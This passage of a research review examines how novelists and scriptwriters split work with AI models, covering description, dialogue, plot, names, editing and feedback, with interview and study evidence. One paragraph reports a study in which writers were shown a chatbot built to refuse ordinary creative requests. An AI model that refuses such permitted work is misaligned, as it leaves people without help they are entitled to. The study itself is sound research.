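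Hart's accounts of the editing conflict. PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 49*, a podcast summary from a company that distributes self-published books, says that Claude writes the draft and two editing programs, ProWritingAid and Marlowe, polish it. Hart then refines the voice, style and depth herself. PublishDrive's *Brave New Bookshelf Episode 64* reports her view that deep editing by AI often creates more problems than it solves, especially when it strips out the author's voice. Yet in the AFP interview, models do the structural editing, and the only person she mentions after the outline stage is the proofreader.

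The AFP version seems more likely for most of her books. If they average 50,000 words, reading four or so a week at 250 words a minute takes about 14 hours. Proofreading is slower, but one person could probably keep up. Hart seems much less likely to have time to rework the voice of four novels a week herself while also outlining the next four and training other authors.

She may well treat her pen names differently. In the second podcast she said she had used the pen name featured in a New York Times article about her for an experiment, publishing books with minimal editing to see how much readers would tolerate. Those books were close to fully delegated, but she may have put far more work into others.

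Hart told PublishDrive that a model can generate text but that the author has to understand structure, pacing and why an emotional turn in a romance works. Different genres need different story structures, and she considers choosing the right one the author's job. She also uses market research to aim most of her titles at particular groups of readers. But according to the first podcast, her outlines are "minimalist" and she brainstorms with ChatGPT, so a model has some part in the planning too.

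The sales figures for Hart's books vary even more than her accounts of the editing. Krass writes in *AI-Assisted Writing* that Hart published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year, and that together they reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, or 250 each. Hart now estimates that she has sold more than a million books in digital, print and audio formats, and earned more than US$1 million so far in 2026. Her sales estimate is more than twenty times the earlier figure, though it covers a longer period and may include older books. She answers critics of the books' quality by saying that they sell, but a large total spread over hundreds of titles is weak support for that, since most of the titles could be selling very little.

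### Joanna Penn's lists

Joanna Penn, the novelist who hosts The Creative Penn, was delegating much less when she interviewed Lepp in March 2023. She wrote in Scrivener, a word processor for long projects, and copied short phrases such as "underwater temple" into Sudowrite to use its Describe button. Penn pictures her scenes clearly but tends to leave out smells and sounds, so she found those suggestions most useful. She did not paste finished paragraphs from a model into her books.

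She mainly wanted lists from ChatGPT. When she could not find a title for a book, she asked for titles based on words related to photography and demons, and got about fifty. She also used it to research her fiction. The author in BookBub's survey who would not hand over any of the writing set a stricter limit.

Penn and Lepp both say they use models to make up for their weaknesses, which for Lepp, a self-described "dialogue-heavy writer", means description. Penn calls herself terrible at dialogue but did not mention asking a model for any, so being bad at it was evidently not enough to make her delegate it.

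Sudowrite promises customers a whole novel in a week, using its Story Bible to turn an idea into an outline and then into thousands of words of text. Lepp (after her experiment), Penn and Marche instead gave the program existing text to embellish or alter. Their accounts describe the product as it was between 2021 and 2023, so they are poor evidence of how many customers now let it draft whole chapters.

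The table compares the four novelists by subtask. A dash means that the sources do not describe it.

| Subtask | Lepp, 2022–23 | Marche, 2023 | Hart, 2025–26 | Penn, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main characters | Herself | – | Herself | – |
| Plot | ChatGPT proposes murders and suspects; she edits them | Himself, from block to block | Herself, with ChatGPT for brainstorming | – |
| First draft | Herself, in plain prose | ChatGPT, in short blocks | Several models, a whole book at once | Herself |
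| Description | Sudowrite expands her sentences | ChatGPT and Sudowrite | Models | Sudowrite suggests details; she chooses |
| Dialogue | Mostly herself | Mostly models | Models; she rates ChatGPT best | – |
| Revision | Herself, with Sudowrite and Quillbot | Himself, mostly through Sudowrite | Models, then a human proofreader | Herself, with ProWritingAid |
| Titles | ChatGPT | – | – | ChatGPT lists them; she chooses |

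Description is the only part of the prose for which all four novelists used a model. This modestly supports the common view that novelists delegate description. There is less support for the view that they keep dialogue and plot for themselves, because Hart uses a model for dialogue and Lepp gets plots from one.

### Model text as the subject of the writing

Genre novelists generally try to blend the model's sentences with their own so that readers can't tell them apart. The American writer Vauhini Vara kept the two distinct in "Ghosts" (2021), an essay about her sister's death. She wrote an opening and had GPT-3, an early language model, continue it. She did this nine times, supplying more of her own text as she went, and printed her sentences in bold to show which were hers.

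The subtasks in the table do not describe this division of labour very well. Vara was not using the model to avoid writing the passages herself, and she had no reason to correct the events it invented, because the essay is partly about its failures to tell her sister's story. Lepp and Hart want generated wording to pass as ordinary fiction, but Vara's essay would lose its point if readers mistook the model's sentences for hers.

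Vara later discussed the limits she set for her book *Searches* in *Processing*, an interview about writing it. She left out one piece because she thought using other people's language without their consent would repeat what she suggests big technology companies do. She replaced it with a chapter that uses other people's writing more consensually. Lepp refuses to borrow Jim Butcher's voice for a similar reason, though she and Vara otherwise want very different things from a model.

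The Canadian novelist Sheila Heti built a chatbot on an early version of Chai, a chatbot app, and her essay "Chasing Alice" is about how people treated it. Some users spoke to it violently about sex, according to The Yale Review's *What Was AI?*, which introduces the essay.

Christopher Sorrentino, a literary novelist with seven published books, turned to language models after a long period of difficulty. In 2017 he had finished a long section of a new novel and sensed that something was wrong with it. He says in The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free* that writing had stopped feeling like experimenting and that AI made it fun again. Lepp had nearly the opposite experience when she let Sudowrite lead, perhaps partly because she had a deadline and already knew her fictional world well, whereas Sorrentino was stuck and wanted to be surprised.

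### Who agrees to be interviewed

Several of the novelists who describe their methods in public also earn money from AI writing. Sudowrite was paying Lepp to write tips for its blog by the end of 2022. Penn's website has an affiliate link to Sudowrite. Hart's business has trained several hundred people in her method, and she is about to launch Authorythm, a program for authors who use AI. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* objects that both romance authors in the New York Times article sell courses on writing with AI. These interests give the novelists a reason to present the method as effective and firmly under human control, though they do not make the accounts false. Those two claims are also the hardest to check in Hart's accounts.

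Hostility keeps other authors quiet about using AI. Hart told AFP that she had received tens of thousands of hate messages and several death threats. The agency notes that few authors who use AI will speak publicly and show their faces. Even Lepp mostly said nothing when colleagues in her groups said they never used a model's words.

Authors who tried a model and gave it up rarely get profiled. One MetaFilter commenter, who was always looking for such help, found Sudowrite annoying and a waste of time because its words did not "feel right at all". Hart's results are also hard to separate from her experience. She told PublishDrive that she had written 90 books before she started using Claude. A beginner who copied her five steps would lack the judgement she uses in the first.

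A handful of interviews cannot show how common these methods are. Copple's *How fiction writers are using AI* reported that Reddit's forum for people who write with AI had 181,000 members, but membership does not show whether someone works like Penn or like Hart. In Bernoff's survey, only a minority of fiction authors had AI draft any text, and Hart's output is extreme even among that minority.

Novelists occasionally reveal their methods by accident. 404 Media's *Authors Are Accidentally Leaving AI Prompts In their Novels* reports on *Darkhollow Academy: Year 2*, a fantasy romance by Lena McDonald. In chapter three, a scene between the heroine and a dragon prince is interrupted by a model's note that it has rewritten the passage to be closer to the style of another novelist, J. Bree. McDonald had apparently asked for the kind of imitation that Lepp refuses, and it seems nobody read the page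 carefully before the book went on sale.

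## Do fiction and script writers hand over description and keep dialogue and structure?

Studies partly support the common view that writers hand over description and keep dialogue and structure. Researchers who interviewed or watched writers found that many liked getting descriptive details from a model, and that complaints about its dialogue were common. The evidence that writers keep structure for themselves is much weaker. Scriptwriters often thought better of a model's outlines than of its dialogue, and some prose writers let a program lead them into a plot they had not planned.

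How well a study can test this account depends on its method. Researchers who give writers a program that generates a whole script can learn which parts the writers keep or discard, but not what they would have delegated in their own work. Researchers who ask about attitudes learn what writers might accept. In only one of the studies below did researchers observe people who had already taken up AI using their own tools on their own projects.

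### Published writers, scriptwriters and students

In 2022 Google commissioned 13 published writers to write stories of 1,000 to 1,500 words in Wordcraft, a text editor built on its language model LaMDA. Wordcraft could continue a story, expand or rewrite a selected passage, follow a typed request, or chat. The writers included the novelist Robin Sloan, the short-story writer Ken Liu and several poets. *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (Ippolito, Yuan et al., 2022) draws on their journals and interviews over eight weeks.

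The researchers deliberately gave no guidance on how much to use the program, and the writers used it in very different ways. Five treated the workshop as a challenge to build a story largely out of generated text. Liu and two others wrote most of their stories themselves and took ideas and the occasional phrase from the program. Sloan used generated text only in particular sections.

Scriptwriters had less choice about what to delegate when they tried Dramatron, a DeepMind system that ran on a model called Chinchilla. *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2022) describes sessions of about two hours in which 15 theatre and film professionals wrote scripts with it. The writer supplies a log line, a summary of the central conflict in a sentence or so. Dramatron then generates a title, the characters, a plot outline made of scene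 summaries, a description of each location and, finally, the dialogue for each scene. Chinchilla could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so Dramatron relied on the outline to keep the story coherent.

At every step, the writer could edit Dramatron's output, ask for another version or have the program continue. Eight participants mostly cut material, and four mostly added to it. But Dramatron works by producing the first version of everything except the log line, so every participant let it write those first versions.

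Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited creative-writing students, who also started from a generated draft, this time by GPT-3.5. The students then sent a chatbot between 4 and 115 requests per story and found it most useful for rewriting paragraphs and for feedback. The researchers measured how much of each reply's wording ended up in the finished story. Of the ten requests whose replies students reused most, nine asked for help with wording, such as a better name than "Suzanne" or richer imagery for a flat sentence. Planning accounted for seven of the ten requests whose replies they reused least, including one student's question about why a dog and its owner might become estranged.

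The students may have used more of the planning help than these figures suggest. The measure counts matching words, so if a student took the model's reason for the estrangement and wrote it in her own sentences, the idea would count as unused. Still, the students' comments are consistent with the figures. Several found the model's ideas clichéd, and one thought the model worked better as an editing tool than as a source of ideas.

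### Where writers say they would accept help

In *Holding the Line*, a study at Meta, Behrooz, Tian and colleagues (2024) asked which kinds of AI help writers would welcome. They interviewed 37 people in the United States, from hobbyists to experienced novelists and screenwriters, soon after a screenwriters' strike in which AI had been a major issue. Each participant tried ChatGPT on a storytelling task of their choice and looked at sketches of possible writing tools. From the interviews, the researchers mapped openness to AI across five stages of writing and three modes.

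The stages are parts of a project, though writers don't always go through them in order:

- *Ideation* is playing with the core ideas of a possible story.
- *Drafting* means starting to write somewhere, for example with a beginning, the plot or a scene.
- *Story management* covers research, indexing ideas and keeping track of characters and details.
- *Feedback* is a trusted reader's response to an early draft.
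- *Revision* means refining every aspect of the text.

The modes describe a writer's purpose in a given project. In hedonic mode she writes casually, for fun or to learn. In scribe mode she has a specific goal and perhaps a deadline, and she writes mainly for a reason other than pleasure, such as wages. In artiste mode she seeks self-expression and perfection in a craft she has studied for years.

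| Mode | Ideation | Drafting | Story management | Feedback | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Scribe | Open | Partly open | Open | Open | Partly open |
| Artiste | Partly open | Reserved | Open | Open | Reserved |

"Partly open" means that most writers would accept some help, or accept it on conditions. A common condition was that the AI offer creative ideas only when asked. Some writers wanted concrete suggestions, while others wanted abstract ones they could work out themselves.

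Story management and feedback were the only stages at which writers in every mode were open to help. Many saw help with story management as an extension of the software they already used, such as Scrivener. They also expected a program's feedback to be more objective than a friend's.

Behrooz and colleagues give no counts for the cells in their map, so it shows a pattern in the interviews but not how many people held each view. It also can't show whether writers treat description and dialogue differently, because both fall under drafting. It does suggest that the most protective writers guard all of their wording. They were more willing to accept help with the ideas for a story than with a paragraph about the weather, which counts against the claim that writers hand over description first and structure last.

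### Newer studies and writers' own habits

LaMDA, Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 are obsolete. In 2022 a writer complained that a program forgot the beginning of her story, a limit that current models have largely overcome.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *I'm not thinking anymore, just following the path*, observed 16 digital comics authors, most of whom had been making comics for one to three years. The participants used ChatGPT 3.5, already an older model when the study was published, to develop a storyline and design a main character. They then drew that character with the image generator Midjourney. The researchers placed each participant on a five-level scale, from accepting everything the AI produced to not using it.

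More than half of the writers accepted the AI's storyline whole or with slight changes, and more than half did the same with the character design. This is weaker evidence that writers hand over structure than it may seem, because few people would insist on their own storyline under the study's conditions. The researchers told the writers to use AI, chose the topic (school) and allowed about ten minutes for each of the two tasks, although the writers could ask for more time.

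The writers' plans are probably a better guide to their habits. After each of the three steps, the researchers asked the writers how much they would like to delegate next time. The desired level of delegation changed in 28 of the 48 answers and fell in 23 of those 28. The writers' complaints included unoriginal results, the work of refining prompts and a feeling that they had stopped thinking for themselves.

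Fabula, a newer program from Google DeepMind, shows a script next to a detailed plan of the story. The plan divides the story into scenes and each scene into beats, which are passages of a few lines in which something dramatically significant happens. For *Fabula* (2026), Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues consulted 42 experts, mostly from theatre, film and television. They interviewed 18 and held three-hour sessions with 25; one person did both. Participants in the sessions spent 90 minutes watching a presentation and trying the program, which then ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and has since moved to newer Gemini models.

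The best evidence on what writers choose to delegate comes from *From Pen to Prompt* (Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues, 2024). Between November 2023 and July 2024, the researchers interviewed 18 creative writers who already used AI and watched nearly all of them work on a current project for about half an hour. The writers used their usual programs, including ChatGPT, Claude, Sudowrite and its competitor Novelcrafter.

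Six of the 18 writers used AI only for supporting tasks, such as research and feedback, and wrote all the text themselves. Four generated text and refined it sentence by sentence, and five generated and revised entire scenes or chapters. The researchers did not put the other three, two poets and a lyricist, in any of these groups. Poets tended to treat generated text as raw material, while personal essayists mostly refused to use any.

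Guo and colleagues recruited partly through online forums about AI, so these numbers don't measure how common each habit is among writers in general. They show that people who have settled into using AI disagree about whether to delegate wording in general, regardless of whether it is description or dialogue.

### Description

Writers in several of the studies asked models for descriptive detail. The Dramatron paper, by Mirowski and colleagues, cites an earlier study of four novelists who tried GPT-2, which listed creating descriptions among the model's uses. In the Wordcraft workshop, Eugenia Triantafyllou used the chatbot to work out what the Worm-Mothers, godlike beings in her story, looked like. It suggested, among other things, that they swallow birds whole.

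One self-published novelist in the study by Guo and colleagues does not naturally think in descriptions and uses AI to supply them. This writer had written three books without giving the main character a hair colour. Jennifer Lepp similarly has Sudowrite add detail to her plain drafts.

Writers were much less pleased with longer descriptive passages. The professionals who worked with Dramatron tended to delete its longer descriptions of locations and rewrite its descriptions of characters. One likely reason is that a script needs only a line or two about a place and leaves the rest to a designer or director. But prose writers also complained. One of the students found GPT-3.5's description as formulaic as its dialogue, and Sloan wondered why he should use Wordcraft to add details he might have thought of himself.

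Another student worked around the problem by having the model rewrite passages in bulk with more imagery, then picking out the few good phrases and ignoring the rest. The studies agree that writers ask for descriptive details, but not that they accept finished descriptions. On the scale of delegation, most of this evidence is about writers asking for options or having their own text rewritten.

### Dialogue

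The complaints about dialogue are more consistent. In early tests, GPT-3.5 wrote so much exposition and so little dialogue that Chakrabarty and colleagues added a ready-made prompt for inserting dialogue. Dramatron's characters sometimes repeated themselves, in one case for a whole scene about a broken boiler. They also said exactly what they wanted, and several of the professionals complained that the lines lacked the subtext that makes them worth acting.

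A theatre company staged five Dramatron scripts at the Edmonton Fringe festival in August 2022, with a cast who read the first half aloud and improvised the ending. One reviewer found the lines somewhat flat but thought this suited the performers' deadpan comedy. Flat dialogue can work in a comedy about a play written by a robot, but it is not much use to a dramatist who wants characters to sound like real people.

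A writer who later tried Fabula found it "not great at dialogue" but "really good at setting scenes". A television screenwriter said they would move Fabula's first draft into an ordinary script editor and change the dialogue there. An executive producer thought that pasting in generated dialogue without completely rewriting it was the most pessimistic way to use AI. These opinions are about a 2025 model, so weak dialogue was not limited to the earliest programs. The writer who was unimpressed by the dialogue in general still said they were stealing a one-liner for a drag queen.

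People asked for dialogue even though they disliked the results. One student wanted a scene in which Sarah tells David that she is transgender, with quirky Midwestern speech and no obvious exchanges. Another loved being able to have the model insert a conversation. Writers also generate dialogue they don't intend to publish. A novelist in the study by Guo and colleagues had characters talk to each other to find ideas, and some of Meta's participants liked the thought of talking to their own characters when they were stuck.

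The studies broadly agree, then, that scriptwriters rewrite generated dialogue. They give much less support to the idea that writers never ask for it.

### Background lines in games

Game writing offers the clearest case of a company setting out to delegate dialogue. In March 2023, the French publisher Ubisoft announced Ghostwriter, a program from its research department that drafts "barks", the short lines or sounds that background characters make when something triggers them. For example, a guard might mutter about a noise, or two people in a crowd might exchange a remark as the player walks past.

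According to Ubisoft, a scriptwriter using Ghostwriter creates a character and chooses the type of line. The program offers variations in pairs, and the writer picks one of each pair and edits it freely. Ubisoft says the program uses these choices to improve its later suggestions. The company's stated aim was to give scriptwriters more time for other parts of the story.

Barks are sensible to delegate because a large game needs many versions of the same remark, and a writer can judge each one at a glance. They are also easy for a model to write, since a guard's reaction to a noise doesn't need subtext or knowledge of earlier events in the story. This information comes from the company that built the tool, and it does not show how many of the drafted lines reached players or how much the writers changed them.

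The claim that writers keep dialogue is too broad, as Ghostwriter shows. A scriptwriter may let a program draft forty ways to say "Who's there?" and still write every line of the scene in which the hero's brother betrays him.

### Plot and outline

The claim that writers keep structure for themselves is the weakest part of this account. Outlining or plotting was among the three most common uses of AI in BookBub's survey of authors, but that figure did not distinguish asking for possible twists from letting the model decide what happens. The interview studies make that distinction possible.

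Writers commonly asked for options. Nelly Geraldine García-Rosas found Wordcraft's chatbot excellent for talking through plot and characters, and the students asked GPT-3.5 for alternative endings and ways to develop a conversation. The students often disliked the suggestions, and one complained that every ending included a lesson. Writers still control the plot, though, because they can reject all of the suggestions.

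Writers can lose control of the plot without asking for an outline. Three participants in the Wordcraft workshop, Sloan, Aaron Winslow and Yudhanjaya Wijeratne, abandoned the stories they had in mind and wrote the ones that the program's suggestions led to. Winslow found this the most successful way to use Wordcraft, but thought its short memory made it hard to use for plot outlines. The model evidently couldn't plan his story well, but its suggestions for what came next could still determine the plot.

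One of the students had a similar experience but enjoyed it less. This student often went along with the model's narrative because stepping back into the story to edit it felt unpleasant.

A self-published novelist in the study by Guo and colleagues had AI create the main plot of a book to finish it faster in an unfamiliar genre. The novelist then felt that the book was less their own and used AI less on the next project. On another book, the same novelist had supplied the premise and let AI write the words, but still felt ownership of the idea. This experience is nearly the opposite of the view that writers should keep the wording for themselves.

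The evidence from scriptwriters seems to count even more against the idea that writers hand over description and keep dialogue and structure, but some of it is hard to interpret. Mirowski and colleagues found that people edited the plot outline less than any other part of a Dramatron script. However, they measured editing by comparing the length of each part before and after, so replacing one twist with another of the same length would barely count. They also noticed that people skimmed the text for inspiring lines and paid less attention to whether the whole was coherent. People may have left the outline mostly unchanged because it was good or because they didn't read it very carefully.

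The participants' comments are more convincing. Thirteen of the 15 were enthusiastic about developing a script from log line to outline to scenes. The other two were playwrights who work less linearly. They said they would never start with a story in mind and often find their characters last. For them, having a program produce an outline first was the wrong way to write a play, however good the outline was.

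Fabula's testers gave their strongest praise to its work on structure. One admired how it broke an idea into a workable scene, and another thought it had done better at creating a meaningful emotional arc than at making a good play. But they objected when it altered their plans. One found that adding a character disturbed the rest of the plot, and another complained that every rewrite changed the whole structure. In response, the developers added a lock that protects chosen elements of the plan from later changes. Writers evidently welcomed a proposed structure as long as they could keep the program from changing the parts they had settled on.

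Some designers build this division of labour into their software. Zhang and Davis (2026), in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing*, borrow a technique from animation, in which a lead artist draws the important frames and assistants fill in the rest. In their program, the writer fixes the major events and the state of each character at chosen points, and the model writes the prose between them. The writer keeps the plot but hands over both description and dialogue. The division isn't strict, because the model can also suggest character traits and fill in how someone changes between two fixed points. Twelve writers tried the program and found that it gave them more control than an ordinary language model did. Their reactions show that the design is workable, but they are little evidence of how people write without such a tool.

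The studies disagree on whether writers keep control of structure. They suggest that writers are much more comfortable asking a model for plot ideas than letting it choose the plot, and that several who let it choose wanted to go back to choosing for themselves. Winslow was an exception, perhaps because he was writing a very short story for an experiment and had little to lose if the plot turned out strange.

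### Names and background research

Writers mostly agree on delegating names and lists. In the Wordcraft workshop, Sloan generated a list of ways characters die in fantasy novels, Winslow asked for magical items, and Liu asked for goods for a shop. The students asked GPT-3.5 to name a Swiss hotel and suggest plants for a haunted garden.

The suggestions weren't always good. One Dramatron user found the names it generated silly and full of obvious puns. Wordcraft repeatedly suggested a character called Sarah for every participant's story, because the researchers had used that name in several of the examples used to teach the model its tasks.

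Writers also liked using models for background research. Liu used Wordcraft's chatbot as a thesaurus, quotation finder and general research assistant. One novelist interviewed by Guo and colleagues used ChatGPT for research and turned to Sudowrite for prose only when stuck. Meta's map puts research under story management, where even the artistes were open to help. The reservations were about checking the output. A nonfiction student said GPT-3.5's factual prose was too vague to verify and wanted it to show its sources.

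### Line editing and feedback

The studies differ on line editing. The students liked having selected sentences rewritten, while the writers in artiste mode whom Behrooz and colleagues interviewed were as reserved about revision as about drafting. The Wordcraft participants had mixed results. A request to rewrite a passage in the style of Gertrude Stein might work reasonably well, but the same request for Franz Kafka's style failed. Nearly all the Wordcraft participants noticed that the tool's default voice was bland.

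Experience may explain part of the disagreement, since a student has less reason than an established novelist to think her own wording is already the best. Some of the rest may be explained by the word "revision", which covers every kind of refinement on Meta's map. A writer who rejected help with revision may have been thinking of rewritten paragraphs rather than corrected punctuation.

Far more writers wanted feedback, which leaves them to make the changes themselves. In 2022, the science fiction writer Wole Talabi asked Wordcraft's chatbot which parts of his story needed more detail and did not get coherent answers. A year later, the students all appreciated GPT-3.5's feedback, although many wanted comments on particular sections as well as on the whole draft.

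Fabula was built to generate stories, but so many writers asked for help with existing scripts that the developers added a chatbot to critique them. One participant said the most helpful thing Fabula had produced was its analysis of their own writing.

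## Why do writers keep some tasks for themselves?

A writer who welcomes a model's criticism may still write every scene herself, for any of four reasons. The model may write scenes worse than she does. Writing them herself may give the book her voice, or make her feel that the book is hers. She may enjoy writing them. Checking the model's scenes may also take more effort than writing her own.

Scriptwriters who keep dialogue for themselves because models write it badly would likely delegate it once a model writes it well, but a better model would likely change little for those who enjoy writing it or feel that the characters' speech makes the play theirs. Most writers probably have several reasons, so interviews alone rarely show which one matters most.

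### What editors correct in a generated paragraph

For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) paid 18 trained creative writers to edit 1,057 generated paragraphs of about 200 words each, to find out what is wrong with such prose. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 had written the paragraphs from prompts based on published ones, mostly New Yorker fiction. The prompts told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but the writers still made about eight corrections per paragraph. They sorted nearly all of these into seven kinds of fault. The examples below, about Ruth and Daniel and their dead father's house, are invented.

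| Fault | Generated sentence | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | Ruth gave utterance to a laugh. | Ruth laughed. |
| Poor sentence structure | The kettle boiled, Daniel was looking for cups, Ruth, having sold the house, said nothing. | The kettle boiled. Daniel looked for cups, and Ruth said nothing about the sale. |
| Unnecessary exposition | Daniel slammed the door. He was angry. | Daniel slammed the door. |
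| Cliché | Her heart sank like a stone. | She pushed the card back under the pears. |
| Purple prose | Dusk draped its violet sorrow over the weeping gutters. | It was getting dark, and the gutters leaked. |
| Lack of detail | The kitchen was full of memories. | His pills were still on the kitchen windowsill. |
| Inconsistent tense | Daniel picked up the card and reads it. | Daniel picked up the card and read it. |

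Awkward wording accounted for 28% of the corrections, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The three models did not differ significantly in quality, and all three did slightly worse at fiction than at nonfiction.

Some of these corrections reflect taste. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 corrections per paragraph and the others about six. Even paragraphs with the top quality score received 2.4 corrections on average. A better model would presumably lead to fewer corrections, but a writer with strong habits might always make some.

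### Faults that line editing leaves in place

The models in that experiment are obsolete, and developers can train a model out of a verbal habit fairly quickly, but storytelling habits may last longer. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,272 published short stories with stories that five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote from the same premises. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, then answered 304 questions about every story, such as whether it had subplots or jumped about in time.

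| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Physical sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| Imagery includes smells | 82% | 57% |
| Dialogue serves philosophical debate | 59% | 34% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

A model with these habits would tell Ruth and Daniel's story in order, from the funeral to the sale. Daniel's chest would tighten when he found the estate agent's card, and Ruth would conclude at the end that a home is more than a building.

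Russell and colleagues' classifier used only questions about narrative, not style, and separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The researchers then had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove the seven kinds of fault that the editors had identified, and the classifier's score on the Gemini stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9. Polishing every sentence of a generated story is therefore likely to leave its tidy plot unchanged.

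Not all of these differences are faults. More than half of the human stories also explained their themes, and many readers like a plot without loose ends. The comparison also favours the humans, because editors had chosen their stories for anthologies, while the models wrote without human guidance. A novelist who supplies her own outline can avoid much of the problem.

The results are a good reason for writers to keep plotting for themselves, but what writers delegate doesn't match the results very closely. Scriptwriters often praised generated outlines. Joanna Penn particularly liked a model's suggestions for smells, which models overuse when they write whole stories. The overuse doesn't affect her because she picks one smell from a list. The quality of models' writing better explains why writers keep dialogue for themselves. Scriptwriters complained about characters who say exactly what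 they want, and characters who debate the theme are similar.

### Voice and ownership

For *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), Hwang, Liao and colleagues interviewed 19 professional writers, from poets to science writers, about what makes writing authentic. Most talked more about themselves than about their prose, saying they wanted to draw on their own experience and to feel comfortable putting their names to the work. Fewer defined authenticity as a recognisable style.

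Most of the 19 writers still considered AI-assisted writing authentic as long as they contributed more than the model did, and they did not measure contributions by word count. One called the essential task "content gatekeeping", meaning deciding what goes into the text. The writers preferred help before and after drafting, such as research and feedback. Some also planned to use AI for writing that "requires less authenticity", such as science articles and blog posts promoting products.

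Each writer also wrote two passages of about 200 words with GPT-4 suggesting sentences. For one passage, the researchers had given the model a sample of the writer's work to imitate. Most writers preferred this personalised version, but they asked for suggestions and accepted them at about the same rate with both. If writers rejected suggestions mainly because they sounded wrong, they should have accepted more of the personalised ones. Individuals varied widely. A writer on spiritual subjects accepted 71% of the personalised suggestions and 20% of the others.

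Hwang and colleagues studied so few writers and such short passages that they could easily have missed a modest effect. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) did find one, with personalised suggestions increasing the share of AI wording in people's texts by about five percentage points. The same study offers some of the clearest evidence that losing ownership is a separate harm from losing quality. With ordinary suggestions, people's ratings of how much they owned the text fell by about one point, while judged quality fell by only 0.28 on a seven-point scale. Personalisation restored less than half of the lost ownership.

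Voice and ownership are also separate concerns. All five people who tried the program described in *TombWriter* (2026) said the resulting stories were theirs. One asked, "If not for me, would this exist?" Another hesitated to claim a story because it was so obviously AI-written, and would have expected to "be called out" for copying and pasting it. A model that wrote more convincingly might remove that embarrassment and persuade some writers who now object on grounds of ownership.

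### Deadlines, emails and novels

The same writer may keep control of one text and hand over another. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 writers who had all used AI for writing. It identifies four conditions that affected how much control they gave up: time, importance, confidence and trust.

When short of time, one academic gives ChatGPT an ordered list of points and asks for a draft. A short-story writer would let it do "almost all the work" on an unimportant email, but on an important project would treat it like an editor whose changes the writer can refuse. An essayist has little trust in the model and says there are "always a few nitpicks" in any paragraph it writes.

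Ownership and confidence can both affect which tasks a writer keeps. One hobbyist who writes fantasy wants the characters' conversations and thoughts "to be my own work", but gets help describing scenes because "I'm not that great at" it. Even if models improved at both tasks, this writer would still have a reason to write the dialogue without help.

Someone who struggles with a task can benefit from a model that isn't very good at it, but an accomplished stylist has less to gain from the same model, even if she doesn't object to using it.

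Reza and colleagues found that writers protect what they see as their main contribution. Academics and other nonfiction writers tend to guard their ideas and accept help with wording. Literary writers tend to do the reverse. One professional novelist feels the most ownership over "how sentences are sculpted" and thinks many of the ideas behind the novels are already common in the culture. The same novelist would delegate most of the work of writing up a research paper because the format is so rigid.

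The quality of the model alone doesn't easily explain the novelist's two attitudes, since the writer and the available software are the same in both cases. Quality may still play some part, because a model can write a conventional research paper more easily than a distinctive literary sentence. The novelist also breaks grammatical rules on purpose and does not want a program to correct them.

Some writers would object even more to a model that learned their style. A professional screenwriter told Reza and colleagues, "I would feel a little violated." One person who tested Fabula told Mirowski and colleagues that it couldn't mimic an author's voice and that "you wouldn't really want it to anyway". Software developers don't seem to have designed for these writers. Reza and colleagues reviewed published research on writing tools and found that half of the 20 systems for creative writing were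 built for active co-writing, the design they consider most likely to threaten ownership.

### Work that writers would miss

Enjoyment is hard to separate from ownership because people tend to feel that work they wanted to do is theirs. One respondent to *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), a survey of mostly heavy AI users, described a task they felt little ownership of as one they would "rather not have had to do in the first place". Being able to do the task without AI mattered less. 42% said they could definitely have done their high-ownership task without it, compared with 63% for the low-ownership task.

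Some writers keep a task because they hope to get better at it. For *Beyond Compliance* (2026), Qin, Fan and Zhu showed 22 creative writers a chatbot that refused ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story, and asked for their reactions. The writers thought that technical requests suited AI but that creative ones called for their own reflection, which they linked to personal growth. A writer with this attitude may keep a task because she is bad at it, which is the same reason the fantasy writer delegated description.

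Several of Fabula's testers disliked the role they had when using the program. One did not want to be "reduced to just a sort of arbiter" of good and bad text, and recommended leaving the phone at home and going for a walk instead. Jennifer Lepp is perhaps the best example of this objection, because she liked the chapters Sudowrite generated but not how she felt about them.

Enjoyment can also lead a writer to delegate more. Christopher Sorrentino took up language models because they made writing fun again. If a new model is more surprising or less tedious to use, writers like him may use it more, even if its prose is no better.

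### When checking costs more than writing

The editors who corrected the 1,057 paragraphs usually took three hours over a batch of 25, or about seven minutes per paragraph and 1,700 words an hour. Ordinary editing would be faster, because they also had to label every correction, but their rate suggests that a quick writer might save little time by repairing generated prose. A playwright interviewed about Fabula said that reviewing its versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch, because it produced so much "amateur-level material".

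A better model would address part of the playwright's complaint by producing fewer bad scenes, but someone would still have to read the good ones and choose between them.

Checking is especially important to people who make data stories, which combine charts and text to explain data. *Harnessing LLMs Without Surrendering Control* (2026) reports interviews with 12 experienced data-story authors. They readily delegated coding, debugging and data processing, but mostly kept control of the story's order, claims and visual design. One author's team chose the charts themselves and had a model write all the code. Exceptions included an author who would accept a drafted narrative but would probably not ask for help with design.

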